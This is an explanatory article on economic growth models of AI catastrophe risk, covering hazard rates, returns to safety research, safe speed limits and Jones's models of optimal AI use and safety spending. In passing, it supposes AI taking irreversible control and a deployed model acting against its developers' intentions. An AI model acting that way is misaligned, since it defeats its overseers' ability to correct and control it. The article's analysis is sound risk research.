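# How assumed returns to safety research shape the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development

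## What the models measure: risk, speed and returns

Growth models of catastrophic risk build on ordinary models of long-run economic growth, which describe how research adds to a stock of ideas and how ideas raise living standards. They add the danger that some of the advances that make people richer could also destroy them. Some of these models treat technology in general. By 2026 economists had also built versions for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at the leading laboratories. In those versions, the scarce resource is computing power.

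The models concern a catastrophe from which there is no recovery. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a narrower definition, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Under either definition, the question is whether faster AI development makes the catastrophe more likely over the whole future, makes it less likely, or only makes it come sooner.

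The models rely mainly on two quantities. Capability, A, is the level of the technology, which brings both the benefits and the danger. Safety knowledge, B, is the stock of methods that lower the danger. For AI, those methods include alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside an AI system) and testing. How fast B grows depends on assumptions about safety research, which differ considerably between modellers.

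### From a hazard rate to a probability of survival

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Total risk, H, is the hazard rate added up over time (the integral of δ). The probability of survival is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total risk of 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the hazard in later months matters only if no catastrophe has already happened.

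When total risk, H, is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, but the gap widens as risk grows. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and H can rise without limit while the probability approaches 100 percent. A hazard rate can also exceed 1. For example, a month at a hazard rate of 1.2 per month carries about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Economists work with total risk, H, because dangers from different periods add. Lowering H by 0.1 multiplies the probability of survival by about 1.105, whatever the starting point. That is a gain of under 3 percentage points if the chance of survival starts at 25 percent, and more than 8 if it starts at 80 percent. The same reduction in H can therefore appear as very different gains in survival in two papers.

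### Why the hazard rate has to fall, and how fast

Over an unlimited future, a constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain. At 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard H reaches 1 after a thousand years, and the chance of having survived is 37 percent. After ten thousand years, H is 10 and the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that survival is possible only if total risk is finite.

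A falling hazard rate does not guarantee that the cumulative hazard, H, stays finite. Suppose the rate is 1 percent in year 1 and falls in proportion to 1/t, reaching 0.1 percent in year 10 and 0.01 percent in year 100. The period from year 1 to year 10 adds 0.023 to H, as does every later tenfold stretch, so H grows without limit. If the rate instead falls in proportion to 1/t², H totals 0.01 over the infinite future. In general, when the rate falls in proportion to 1/t^k, H stays finite only if k is greater than 1. H also stays finite if the rate falls by a fixed percentage each year. For example, a rate that starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 2 percent annually gives an H of 0.5 and a 61 percent chance of survival.

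The infinite horizon is an idealisation, sometimes a severe one. In the 1/t example, H is still only 0.14 after a million years, which leaves an 87 percent chance of having survived that long, although the probability of surviving forever is zero. How quickly H builds up therefore matters even when a model implies that catastrophe is inevitable. In Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), an earlier, separate paper with the same title as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, surviving forever means only that civilisation does not destroy itself. The models exclude natural extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year.

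Some models of AI avoid the infinite horizon. In his baseline, Gan counts hazard only during a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period is the model's whole long run, and it lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that the danger ends after it, so total risk is finite.

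### Short-run and long-run trade-offs

Suppose slow development means a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year for 40 years and no danger afterwards. Total risk is 0.20 and the probability of survival 82 percent. Faster development doubles the hazard rate to 1 percent a year. Whether that is worse depends on how long the dangerous period now lasts:

| Path | Hazard rate while danger lasts | Years of danger | Total risk H | Probability of survival |
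|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5% a year | 40 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Fast, danger ends early | 1% a year | 15 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Fast, danger ends in half the time | 1% a year | 20 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Fast, danger drags on | 1% a year | 30 | 0.30 | 74% |

All three fast paths involve a short-run trade-off, in which faster growth of capability raises the hazard rate for a while. Only the path with 30 years of danger involves a long-run trade-off, in which faster growth of capability raises total risk. With 20 years of danger, the catastrophe is as likely as on the slow path but would come sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper on the value of speeding up science, similarly describes the favourable case as one with bigger risks each year but fewer years of risk.

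Such comparisons depend a good deal on the time horizon. Over the first 15 years, the chance of catastrophe is 14 percent on the path where danger ends early and 7 percent on the slow path, so anyone looking only that far ahead would choose the slow path. The slow path's cumulative risk does not reach 14 percent until year 30.

The probability of eventual survival leaves out how soon a catastrophe is likely to happen. That probability is zero whether the annual hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent or 1 percent forever, but the expected time until catastrophe is 1,000 years at the lower rate and 100 years at the higher one. People alive today have good reason to care about that difference.

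The effect of a change in speed also depends on the source of the danger. The usual distinction is between state risk and transition risk, and it goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. State risk accrues for as long as a given level of technology is in use. For instance, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a deployed AI model has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Transition risk, which some papers call step risk, comes from each advance to a new level of technology, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

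### Four things called "returns to safety research"

Returns to safety research are, loosely, how much extra protection an extra unit of safety effort provides. Economists put assumptions about these returns in at least four places in their equations, and a claim that is true of one can be false of the others.

Doubling research effort multiplies the flow of new safety knowledge by 2^λ. When λ is below 1, the flow less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at one half, for example, it rises by 41 percent. Aschenbrenner allows any λ above zero and up to 1.

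The same idea appears in other forms. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner, society gives up consumption to lower the hazard rate directly, with no stock of knowledge in between. The hazard rate is proportional to the share of output consumed, raised to a power p. If p is 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption lowers the hazard rate by 19 percent, and giving up a second tenth lowers it by another 17 percent of the original rate. Gan's models use the share of computing power devoted to safety, raised to a power q. In one of them, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), q is one half, so quadrupling that share doubles the half of learning that depends on dedicated computing power. The other half needs none and does not change, so learning overall becomes only 1.5 times as fast.

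**How past safety knowledge affects new discoveries.** *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), a survey of idea-based growth theory, describes two possibilities. Earlier discoveries may make later ones easier, because researchers stand on the shoulders of their predecessors, or harder, as if researchers were fishing in a pond with only a hundred fish. The exponent φ is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Doubling the existing stock of knowledge multiplies the flow of new knowledge, for the same effort, by 2^φ. Jones's simple model has constant returns to the number of researchers whatever the value of φ, so the assumption about how past knowledge affects discovery is separate from the assumption about returns to adding researchers.

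The words "decreasing", "constant" and "increasing" apply to both exponents, with 1 as the dividing line:

- Decreasing returns mean that doubling today's effort less than doubles today's discoveries (λ below 1), or that doubling the stock of knowledge less than doubles them (φ below 1), so that steady effort adds an ever smaller percentage to the stock.
- Constant returns mean that discoveries double exactly (λ or φ equal to 1), and when φ is 1, steady effort adds the same percentage every year.
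- Increasing returns mean that discoveries more than double (λ or φ above 1), and when φ is above 1, steady effort adds a growing percentage.

A φ between 0 and 1 is easy to misread. Past knowledge does help in that range, and returns are still decreasing.

In the models, the exponent a measures how strongly capability raises the hazard rate, and the exponent b measures how strongly safety knowledge lowers it. The same knowledge can be more effective against some dangers than others, as when ten swimming lessons remove most of the danger of a calm pool but much less of the danger of a stormy sea. The hazard rate is proportional to A^a × B^(−b), where A is capability and B is safety knowledge. Doubling safety knowledge therefore multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(−b), which halves it when b = 1 and cuts it to a quarter when b = 2. If capability and safety knowledge both double while a = 1 and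 b = 0.5, the hazard rate still rises by 41 percent.

The choice of units can hide an assumption about returns to research. Gan measures safety knowledge by the protection it provides, so adding 0.69 to his stock halves the hazard rate, however large the stock already is. If research adds a fixed amount per month on that scale, the hazard rate at a given capability and pace falls by a fixed percentage per month. To get the same path from B^(−b), B has to grow by a fixed percentage per month, and under steady effort that requires φ = 1, which is a fairly generous assumption.

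More capable AI may make accidents worse, but it may also make safety research more productive, since safety researchers can use the models they study. The exponent η measures this second effect. Doubling capability multiplies the safety knowledge that a given effort produces by 2^η, so η = 0 means that better AI does not make safety research more productive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, believes the effect is large. Gan reports him as saying that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan's equations let the yield of safety research vary with capability, but his main numerical scenario holds it constant.

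| Symbol | What it describes | What a doubling does |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Research effort today | Twice the effort: new safety knowledge × 2^λ |
| φ | Existing safety knowledge | Twice the stock: new safety knowledge × 2^φ |
| η | Capability as a research tool | Twice the capability: new safety knowledge × 2^η |
| b | Protection from safety knowledge | Twice the stock: hazard rate × 2^(−b) |
| a | Danger from capability or consumption | Twice the level: hazard rate × 2^a |
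| p | Share of output consumed | Twice the share: hazard rate × 2^p |
| q | Share of computing power given to safety | Twice the share: its contribution × 2^q |

For example, a laboratory might have 100 units of safety knowledge and normally add 10 a year. If it quadruples its effort and λ is one half, it adds 20. With capability held fixed and b equal to 1, the hazard rate then falls by 17 percent over the year, compared with 9 percent under normal effort. With b equal to 3, it falls by 42 percent instead of 25. Safety research has diminishing returns in the sense measured by λ in both cases, but λ alone is a poor guide to how far the danger falls. If capability had doubled before the year began, with η equal to 1, the laboratory would have added 20 units with normal effort, but the doubling would also have multiplied the hazard rate by 2^a.

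## Safety knowledge under decreasing, constant and increasing returns

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation for how many new ideas a given amount of effort yields. In his 2019 paper, Aschenbrenner uses one for safety research:

new safety knowledge per year = S^λ × B^φ

Here S is research effort, which he counts in scientists, and B is the existing stock of safety knowledge. He assumes φ is below 1.

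Economists have argued about φ for decades. Around 1990, Paul Romer and others built growth models in which φ is, in effect, exactly 1. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) objected that these models predict faster growth as the scale of research increases, which the record of the industrialised economies contradicts. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model with φ below 1, which Aschenbrenner adopts for both safety and ordinary technology.

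Combining the equation with a hazard rate proportional to A^a × B^(−b) gives a small model of how fast capability can grow before safety research falls behind. Both components come from published work, but the combined model is an illustration, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Jones reports its speed limits or probabilities. The model takes the growth rate of capability as given and assumes that better AI does not help safety researchers.

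The hazard rate's annual growth rate is *a* times the growth rate of capability, minus *b* times the growth rate of safety knowledge. If *a* and *b* are both 1, and capability grows 30 percent a year while safety knowledge grows 20 percent, the hazard rate rises 10 percent a year. These rates compound continuously, so growth of 100 percent a year multiplies a quantity by about 2.72 rather than 2.

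### Decreasing returns and the safe speed limit

Dividing the equation by B gives the percentage growth rate of safety knowledge, S^λ / B^(1−φ). When φ is below 1, a larger stock B lowers this rate, so the rate can stay constant only if effort S keeps rising.

Suppose effort grows at rate n. The numerator then grows at rate λn, and the denominator at (1−φ) times the growth rate of B. B's growth slows when its rate is above λn/(1−φ), because the denominator is then growing faster than the numerator, and speeds up when its rate is below that, so the rate settles at λn/(1−φ). Aschenbrenner derives this rate, as does Jones in his 2004 survey, with n as the growth rate of the population.

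The hazard rate falls in the long run if capability grows more slowly than

bλn / (a(1−φ))

This is the safe speed limit. For example, suppose a and b are 1, λ is one half, and safety effort grows 20 percent a year, doubling every three and a half years. The limit is then 10 percent a year when φ is 0, 20 percent when φ is 0.5, and 100 percent when φ is 0.9. When φ is −1, so that past discoveries make new ones harder to find, the limit is 5 percent.

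The limit is very sensitive to φ when φ is close to 1. Raising φ from 0 to 0.1 increases the limit from 10 percent to about 11 percent, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the limit from 100 percent to 200 percent. Halving b, λ or n halves the limit, and so does doubling a.

The risk that accumulates below the limit depends on the margin. The table assumes φ = 0.5, a starting hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, and safety knowledge already growing at its long-run rate of 20 percent.

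| Growth of capability | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 19% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 4.9% | certain |
| 21% | 6.3% | certain |
| 30% | 77% | certain |

Below the limit, total risk equals the starting hazard rate divided by the rate at which the hazard falls. At 10 percent growth the hazard falls 10 percent a year, and total risk is 0.001/0.10, or 0.01. At 19 percent growth it falls only 1 percent a year, and total risk is ten times as large.

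The jump to certainty at 20 percent comes entirely from the infinite horizon. Over 50 years, growth rates of 19 and 21 percent lead to fairly similar outcomes. For someone who cares mainly about the next 50 years, the difference between 21 and 30 percent matters much more than the difference between 19 and 21.

The limit is also a poor guide to the safest speed, because slower capability growth lowers total risk even well below 20 percent. This is because the illustration assumes that safety research proceeds at the same pace however fast capability grows, so any delay gives researchers more time without reducing safety. The same would hold for any value of φ.

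### How long the long run takes

Safety knowledge may take decades to reach its long-run growth rate. Suppose safety knowledge currently grows 10 percent a year and effort grows 20 percent, as before. The table shows how fast safety knowledge is growing ten years later.

| φ | Safe speed limit in the long run | Growth of safety knowledge after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% a year | 10% a year |
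| 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 200% | 25% |
| 1 | no limit | 27% |

After a decade, φ = 0.9 and φ = 1 differ by only 4 percentage points of growth, although only one of them implies a speed limit. Jones makes a similar point about economies in general, writing that the evidence does not necessarily rule out a φ of 0.95 and that the economics of 0.95 and of 1 "cannot be that different".

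A society that relied on the long-run limit could get into serious trouble. Suppose φ = 0.9, where the limit is 100 percent a year, and capability grows at 50 percent a year. Safety knowledge grows at 10 percent a year at first and takes 22 years to reach a growth rate of 50 percent. During those years the hazard rate rises from 0.1 percent a year to more than 16 percent. It then falls towards zero, as the formula predicts, but the total chance of a catastrophe is 93 percent. This is probably the formula's most serious weakness for AI, where the most dangerous period may last only a few years.

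### A fixed number of safety researchers

Safety effort cannot grow 20 percent a year for long, because after 50 years it would be about 22,000 times its starting level. Economic growth faces a milder version of the same limit. Jones attributes roughly 80 percent of post-war American growth to rising education and research intensity, and only about 20 percent to population growth in the countries that generate ideas. The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, and neither can the share of talent or computing power that goes to safety.

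A one-time expansion of safety research has a lasting effect on the hazard rate, but not on how fast capability can safely grow. Suppose φ and λ are both one half and a government quadruples the number of safety researchers, which then keeps growing 20 percent a year. The growth rate of safety knowledge immediately doubles from 20 to 40 percent a year, then drifts back to 20. The stock of safety knowledge ends up four times as large as it would have been, which (with b = 1) cuts the hazard rate to a quarter of what it would have been. Capability still cannot safely grow faster than 20 percent a year. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows the same pattern for living standards: with φ below 1, doing more research raises the level of income but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged.

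If the number of researchers stops growing, safety knowledge still increases, but by a smaller percentage each year. Over long periods it grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1−φ)). Any exponential growth in capability eventually overtakes it, so the safe speed limit is zero.

The hazard rate can fall for a long time before it eventually rises. If φ is 0.5, staff is fixed and safety knowledge initially grows 20 percent a year, the stock of knowledge is 4 times its original size after ten years and 121 times after a hundred. If capability grows 5 percent a year, the hazard rate falls for 30 years, to 28 percent of its starting level. It returns to its starting level after about 94 years and then climbs without limit. If capability grows only 1 percent a year, the hazard rate falls for 190 years, to a sixtieth of its starting level, and returns to that starting level after about 900 years.

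Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a similar fixed schedule. They multiply the hazard by (1+t)^(−2), which could represent policies and tools that improve over time regardless of the accelerating technology. A fixed staff with φ = 0.5 and b = 1 produces the same inverse-square pattern. Capability grows as (1+t)^k. Total risk is finite when k is below 1, but raising k above 1 makes it infinite, so accelerating capability alone reduces the probability of survival to zero. When k is between 1 and 2, catastrophe is still certain because the hazard rate falls forever but too slowly.

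The example shows that faster capability growth can be fatal in the long run, but it is less informative about the periods people plan for. With k = 1.1 and a starting hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe in the first thousand years is about 1 percent.

### Constant and increasing returns

When φ is 1, the growth rate of safety knowledge is a constant times S^λ and doesn't depend on the existing stock of knowledge. A fixed number of researchers then adds the same percentage to the stock every year, and the speed limit depends on the number of researchers. If λ is one half and the current staff adds 10 percent a year, capability can grow at up to 10 percent a year (with a and b equal to 1). Quadrupling the staff permanently raises the limit to 20 percent. With φ = 0.5, the same expansion would raise the growth rate of safety knowledge only temporarily.

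If effort keeps growing, the growth rate of safety knowledge itself grows, at λn a year. In the running example, it rises from 10 to 20 percent in about seven years and keeps doubling at that pace. Capability can then grow at any constant rate without being too fast in the long run, although the hazard rate may rise for a long time first.

The case against φ = 1 comes from research across the whole economy. According to Jones, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, but American income per person kept growing at close to the 1.8 percent a year it had averaged since 1870. With φ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the growth rate should have almost tripled. This evidence is strong for whole economies but weaker for a young field such as AI safety, where many easy problems may remain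 unsolved.

Some economists tried to keep φ = 1 by spreading research over more and more products. If the number of products grows exactly in line with the population, each product gets a constant number of researchers and growth stays steady. Jones (1998) points out that this result depends heavily on the match being exact. If products multiply faster than people, the number of researchers per product shrinks, and progress on each one eventually stops. Similarly, if each new kind of AI system needed its own safety research and the kinds multiplied faster than the researchers, safety knowledge about each kind would stall even with φ = 1.

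With φ above 1, each discovery makes the next so much easier that knowledge grows by a rising percentage each year under constant effort. In the equation, the stock of knowledge becomes infinite after a finite time. If φ is 1.5 and safety knowledge starts out growing 10 percent a year, this takes 20 years with a fixed staff and 11 years if effort grows 20 percent a year. If φ is 1.1, the times are 100 and 24 years, respectively. Real knowledge does not become infinite, so the equation must fail before then. At most, this case suggests that safety research might go through a period of very rapid progress.

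Under increasing returns, there is no speed limit above which catastrophe is certain, because the hazard rate reaches zero at the date of the explosion however fast capability grows. The trade-off between speed and safety applies only to the years before that date, but fast development can still make those years very dangerous. With the fixed staff, φ = 1.5 and a starting hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the total chance of catastrophe is 0.7 percent if capability stands still, 1.2 percent if it grows 10 percent a year, 2.6 percent if it grows 20 percent and 58 percent if it grows 50 percent.

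### When capability follows the same equation

Capability also comes from research, which may have decreasing returns too. Aschenbrenner's model has two sectors, one for consumption and one for safety. In each, scientists produce ideas, and workers use those ideas to make goods. He defines safety goods broadly, including pollution control, nuclear non-proliferation treaties and protective measures in laboratories. The two sectors have the same λ and φ.

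In his model, ideas affect the hazard rate only through the goods they help to make. The hazard rate is proportional to total consumption raised to the power a and to total safety output raised to the power −b (he writes ε and β for these exponents). Total output in a sector is the number of workers multiplied by the stock of ideas raised to a power α, which measures how strongly ideas raise output per worker. He uses totals rather than amounts per person because the danger of climate change depends on total emissions, and the danger of nuclear winter on the total number of weapons.

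His Proposition 1 concerns a society that keeps fixed shares of its scientists and workers in safety. What a society would choose to spend as it grows richer is a separate matter. The steps are short:

- Ideas in both sectors grow at λn/(1−φ), where n is population growth.
- Output per person in both sectors grows at α times that rate, which he calls g.
- Total output in both sectors grows at g + n, because the number of workers grows too.
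- The hazard rate therefore grows at (a − b)(g + n).

If b is larger than a, safety goods lower risk more strongly than consumption raises it, so the hazard rate falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving. If a and b are equal, the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If a is larger, the hazard rate grows without limit.

In a later simulation, Aschenbrenner uses illustrative values of a = 0.4, b = 0.3, population growth of 1 percent and a current hazard rate of about 0.1 percent a year. If output per person also grows 1 percent a year and shares are fixed, the hazard rate rises by 0.2 percent a year, and the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 435 years. If a and b swap values, which leaves the returns to research unchanged, the hazard rate falls by 0.2 percent a year and the chance of surviving forever is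 61 percent.

Aschenbrenner calls a − b the scale effect of existential risk. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) summarises the model as implying that larger economies pose greater annual risks, all else equal, when the scale effect is positive. A general boost to the economy, such as more people working, then raises the hazard rate even though safety gets its usual share of the extra workers, whereas it lowers the hazard rate if the scale effect is negative. According to Aschenbrenner, earlier economic models of catastrophe implicitly set the scale effect to zero, because they assumed that a constant percentage of consumption buys a constant level of protection.

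He thinks a is probably larger than b because technological risk seems to have grown over the past century, even though the share of output that goes to safety has, if anything, risen from almost nothing. He admits he found no good data on safety spending. The hazard rate could also have risen with b larger than a if safety technology advanced more slowly than ordinary technology over that century.

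The scale effect can be too large for any amount of safety work to overcome. Even if nearly everyone works on safety, population growth raises the hazard rate by (a − b)n a year, while better safety technology lowers it by b times αλn/(1−φ). Population growth cancels out of the comparison, so the hazard rate keeps rising if a/b is larger than 1 + αλ/(1−φ). Aschenbrenner takes a range of 0.5 to 2 for αλ/(1−φ) from work on the economy as a whole, since he sees no reason to think that safety research is different. The higher the returns to research, the larger a can be relative to b before catastrophe becomes inevitable. The threshold for a is 1.5 times b at the low end of the range and 3 times b at the high end.

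Jones notes in his 2004 survey that a constant population still produces new ideas, though no longer at an exponential rate. Aschenbrenner's further claim is therefore too strong. He says that halting population growth would not help, because safety technology would stop growing and the hazard rate would stay high. If consumption stayed constant, the hazard rate would fall as a power of time, and total risk would be finite whenever αb/(1−φ) is above 1. With α = 1, φ = 0.75 and b = 0.5, for example, this expression equals 2, and survival is possible however large a is. With φ = 0 it equals 0.5, and Aschenbrenner's pessimism is justified.

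### Returns that differ between safety and capability

Aschenbrenner assumes equal returns in both sectors for lack of evidence that they differ. The simpler illustration, in which the hazard rate depends directly on capability and safety knowledge, shows the effect of unequal returns. Suppose effort in both kinds of research grows 20 percent a year, with λ = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 1.5. These values of a and b mean that safety knowledge lowers the hazard rate somewhat more strongly than capability raises it.

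| φ for capability | φ for safety | Growth of capability | Growth of safety knowledge | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% a year | 20% a year | falls 10% a year |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% | falls 5% |
| −1 | −1 | 5% | 5% | falls 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 10% | rises 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 100% | 20% | rises 70% |

Returns to safety research are decreasing in every row. With φ at −1 in both fields, they decrease steeply, yet the eventual chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent from a starting hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. With φ at 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for capability, safety research is far more productive than in the first case, but catastrophe is certain. Decreasing returns to safety research are therefore not enough to create a long-run trade-off, which depends on whether those returns decrease faster than the returns to capability research, after allowing for how potent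 each kind of knowledge is.

Safety can fall behind capability even when φ is the same in both fields, here 0.5. Safety research may be harder to divide among many people. If its λ is 0.3 while λ for capability stays at 0.5, safety knowledge grows 12 percent a year and the hazard rate rises 2 percent. Effort may also grow at different rates. If capability effort grows 40 percent a year and safety effort 20 percent, the hazard rate rises 10 percent a year.

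The effect of speed on risk depends on what speeds up. Suppose everything runs one and a half times as fast, including the growth of research effort in both capability and safety. With φ at 0.5 in both fields, the chance of catastrophe drops from about 1 percent to 0.7 percent, because the world passes through the same dangerous stages in less time. With φ at 0.5 for capability and 0 for safety, catastrophe is certain at either speed, but it becomes more likely than not within about 53 years instead of about 71. Speeding up capability alone raises total risk whenever that risk was finite before.

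Much of the disagreement about pace is thus about whether capability can speed up without safety knowledge speeding up too. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that technological development also brings forward technological solutions to the risks it creates. They conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

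## Models that assume stopping is safe

Speed limits on capability address only the danger of AI, but other economists weigh that danger against the higher living standards AI could bring, and ask how much risk is worth taking. In several of their models, society can avoid the risk completely by not using advanced AI, so these models have a trade-off between growth and survival even without any assumptions about safety research.

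### How long to use a dangerous technology

Jones presents the simplest such model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024. In the model, advanced AI raises consumption per person at a rate g for as long as society uses it, and it carries a constant hazard rate δ. Society chooses only T, the number of years it uses the AI. Over that time, consumption grows by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). Once society stops, consumption stays constant and the danger disappears. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

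Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should stop when

v = g/δ

Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. His main example assumes a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, though he says his hazard rates are "completely made up", and growth of 10 percent a year, compared with a historical American rate of 2 percent. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

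How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. The utility function, which converts consumption c into well-being, is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū sets how much better life is than death. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling halves the gap between well-being and its upper limit, so rich people gain little from more consumption but would lose a lot by dying.

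With today's consumption set to 1, log utility gives v = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. If the hazard rate is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

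Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety investment, which might lower the risk and make it worth waiting before using the AI. Putting lower hazard rates into his formula gives a rough idea of what successful safety research would do:

| Hazard rate while using AI | Log utility: years of use | Log utility: total chance of catastrophe | γ = 2: years of use | γ = 2: total chance of catastrophe |
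|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

Halving the hazard rate from 1 to 0.5 percent makes a catastrophe more likely overall, because society responds by using the AI for much longer. Under log utility, total risk H equals 1 − 6δ/g, so it keeps rising as the hazard rate δ falls. No economy could grow 10 percent a year for 940 years, but total risk is already clearly rising over much shorter periods. With γ = 2, large safety improvements lower total risk. People are better off in every case by the model's own measure, but anyone who cares mainly about survival can't assume that making AI safer reduces the total risk of catastrophe.

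### A single gamble

Jones also considers a one-time choice. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year forever and there is no risk of extinction. With AI, it grows 10 percent a year forever, but there is some chance that everyone dies immediately. He discounts future well-being at an effective rate of 2 percent a year, half of which reflects ordinary mortality.

With γ = 2, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. Welfare with AI, if everyone survives, is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. Raising the growth rate fivefold adds only about 5 percent to welfare, so the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 4.9 percent. Even immediate infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7 percent. With γ very close to 1, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth is 35 percent.

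The most important exception is when AI also lengthens lives. If it halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

All of these models are about how much risk is worth taking. They provide no evidence that developing AI makes extinction more likely over the long run, because they assume that stopping carries no risk.

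### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The catastrophe, if it happens, comes at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. Its probability is

R × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − ξ)^m]

Here R is the risk without any safety spending, r is the share of it that spending can remove, and m is total spending, measured in years' worth of GDP. The effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's worth of GDP would eliminate. (Jones writes the same function as an exponential, with different symbols.)

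In the baseline, R is 1 percent and both r and ξ are one half. The first year's worth of GDP spent on safety therefore lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, the second by 0.125 and the third by about 0.06. Returns diminish because of the shape of the function, whatever the value of ξ. No amount of spending brings the risk below 0.5 percent. In the model, the timing of spending within the period does not matter, past discoveries do not make later ones easier or harder, and better AI does not help safety researchers.

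Jones sets γ at 2 and values an American life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. His baseline excludes future generations. The optimal spending shares below probably need the correction discussed after the next table, but they show which assumptions matter most.

| Case | Optimal safety spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
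| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% |
| 20% of the risk removable instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% |
| 5 years until the danger instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| 20 years until the danger | 10.2% |
| Future people counted, equal in number to today's population | 29.5% |

As spending becomes more effective and everything else stays the same, the answer rises and then falls. Jones reports the middle three rows, and the other two follow from his equation.

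| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ) | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year | Removable risk actually eliminated | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |
| 99% | 6.9% | 96% | 0.52% |

When ξ is below about 15 percent, safety work achieves too little to be worth its cost. When ξ is very high, a modest budget eliminates nearly all of the removable risk, and spending more would reduce the risk very little further. A small optimal budget can therefore mean either that safety research hardly works or that it works extremely well. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs, mainly those with low risk or ineffective spending.

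These shares look too high for the risks that go with them. In his introduction, Jones suggests that avoiding a 1 percent risk could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year over the next 10 to 20 years. In the baseline, society spends 15.8 percent a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of income in total, to remove only a third of a 1 percent risk. The rest of a life is valued at about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income.

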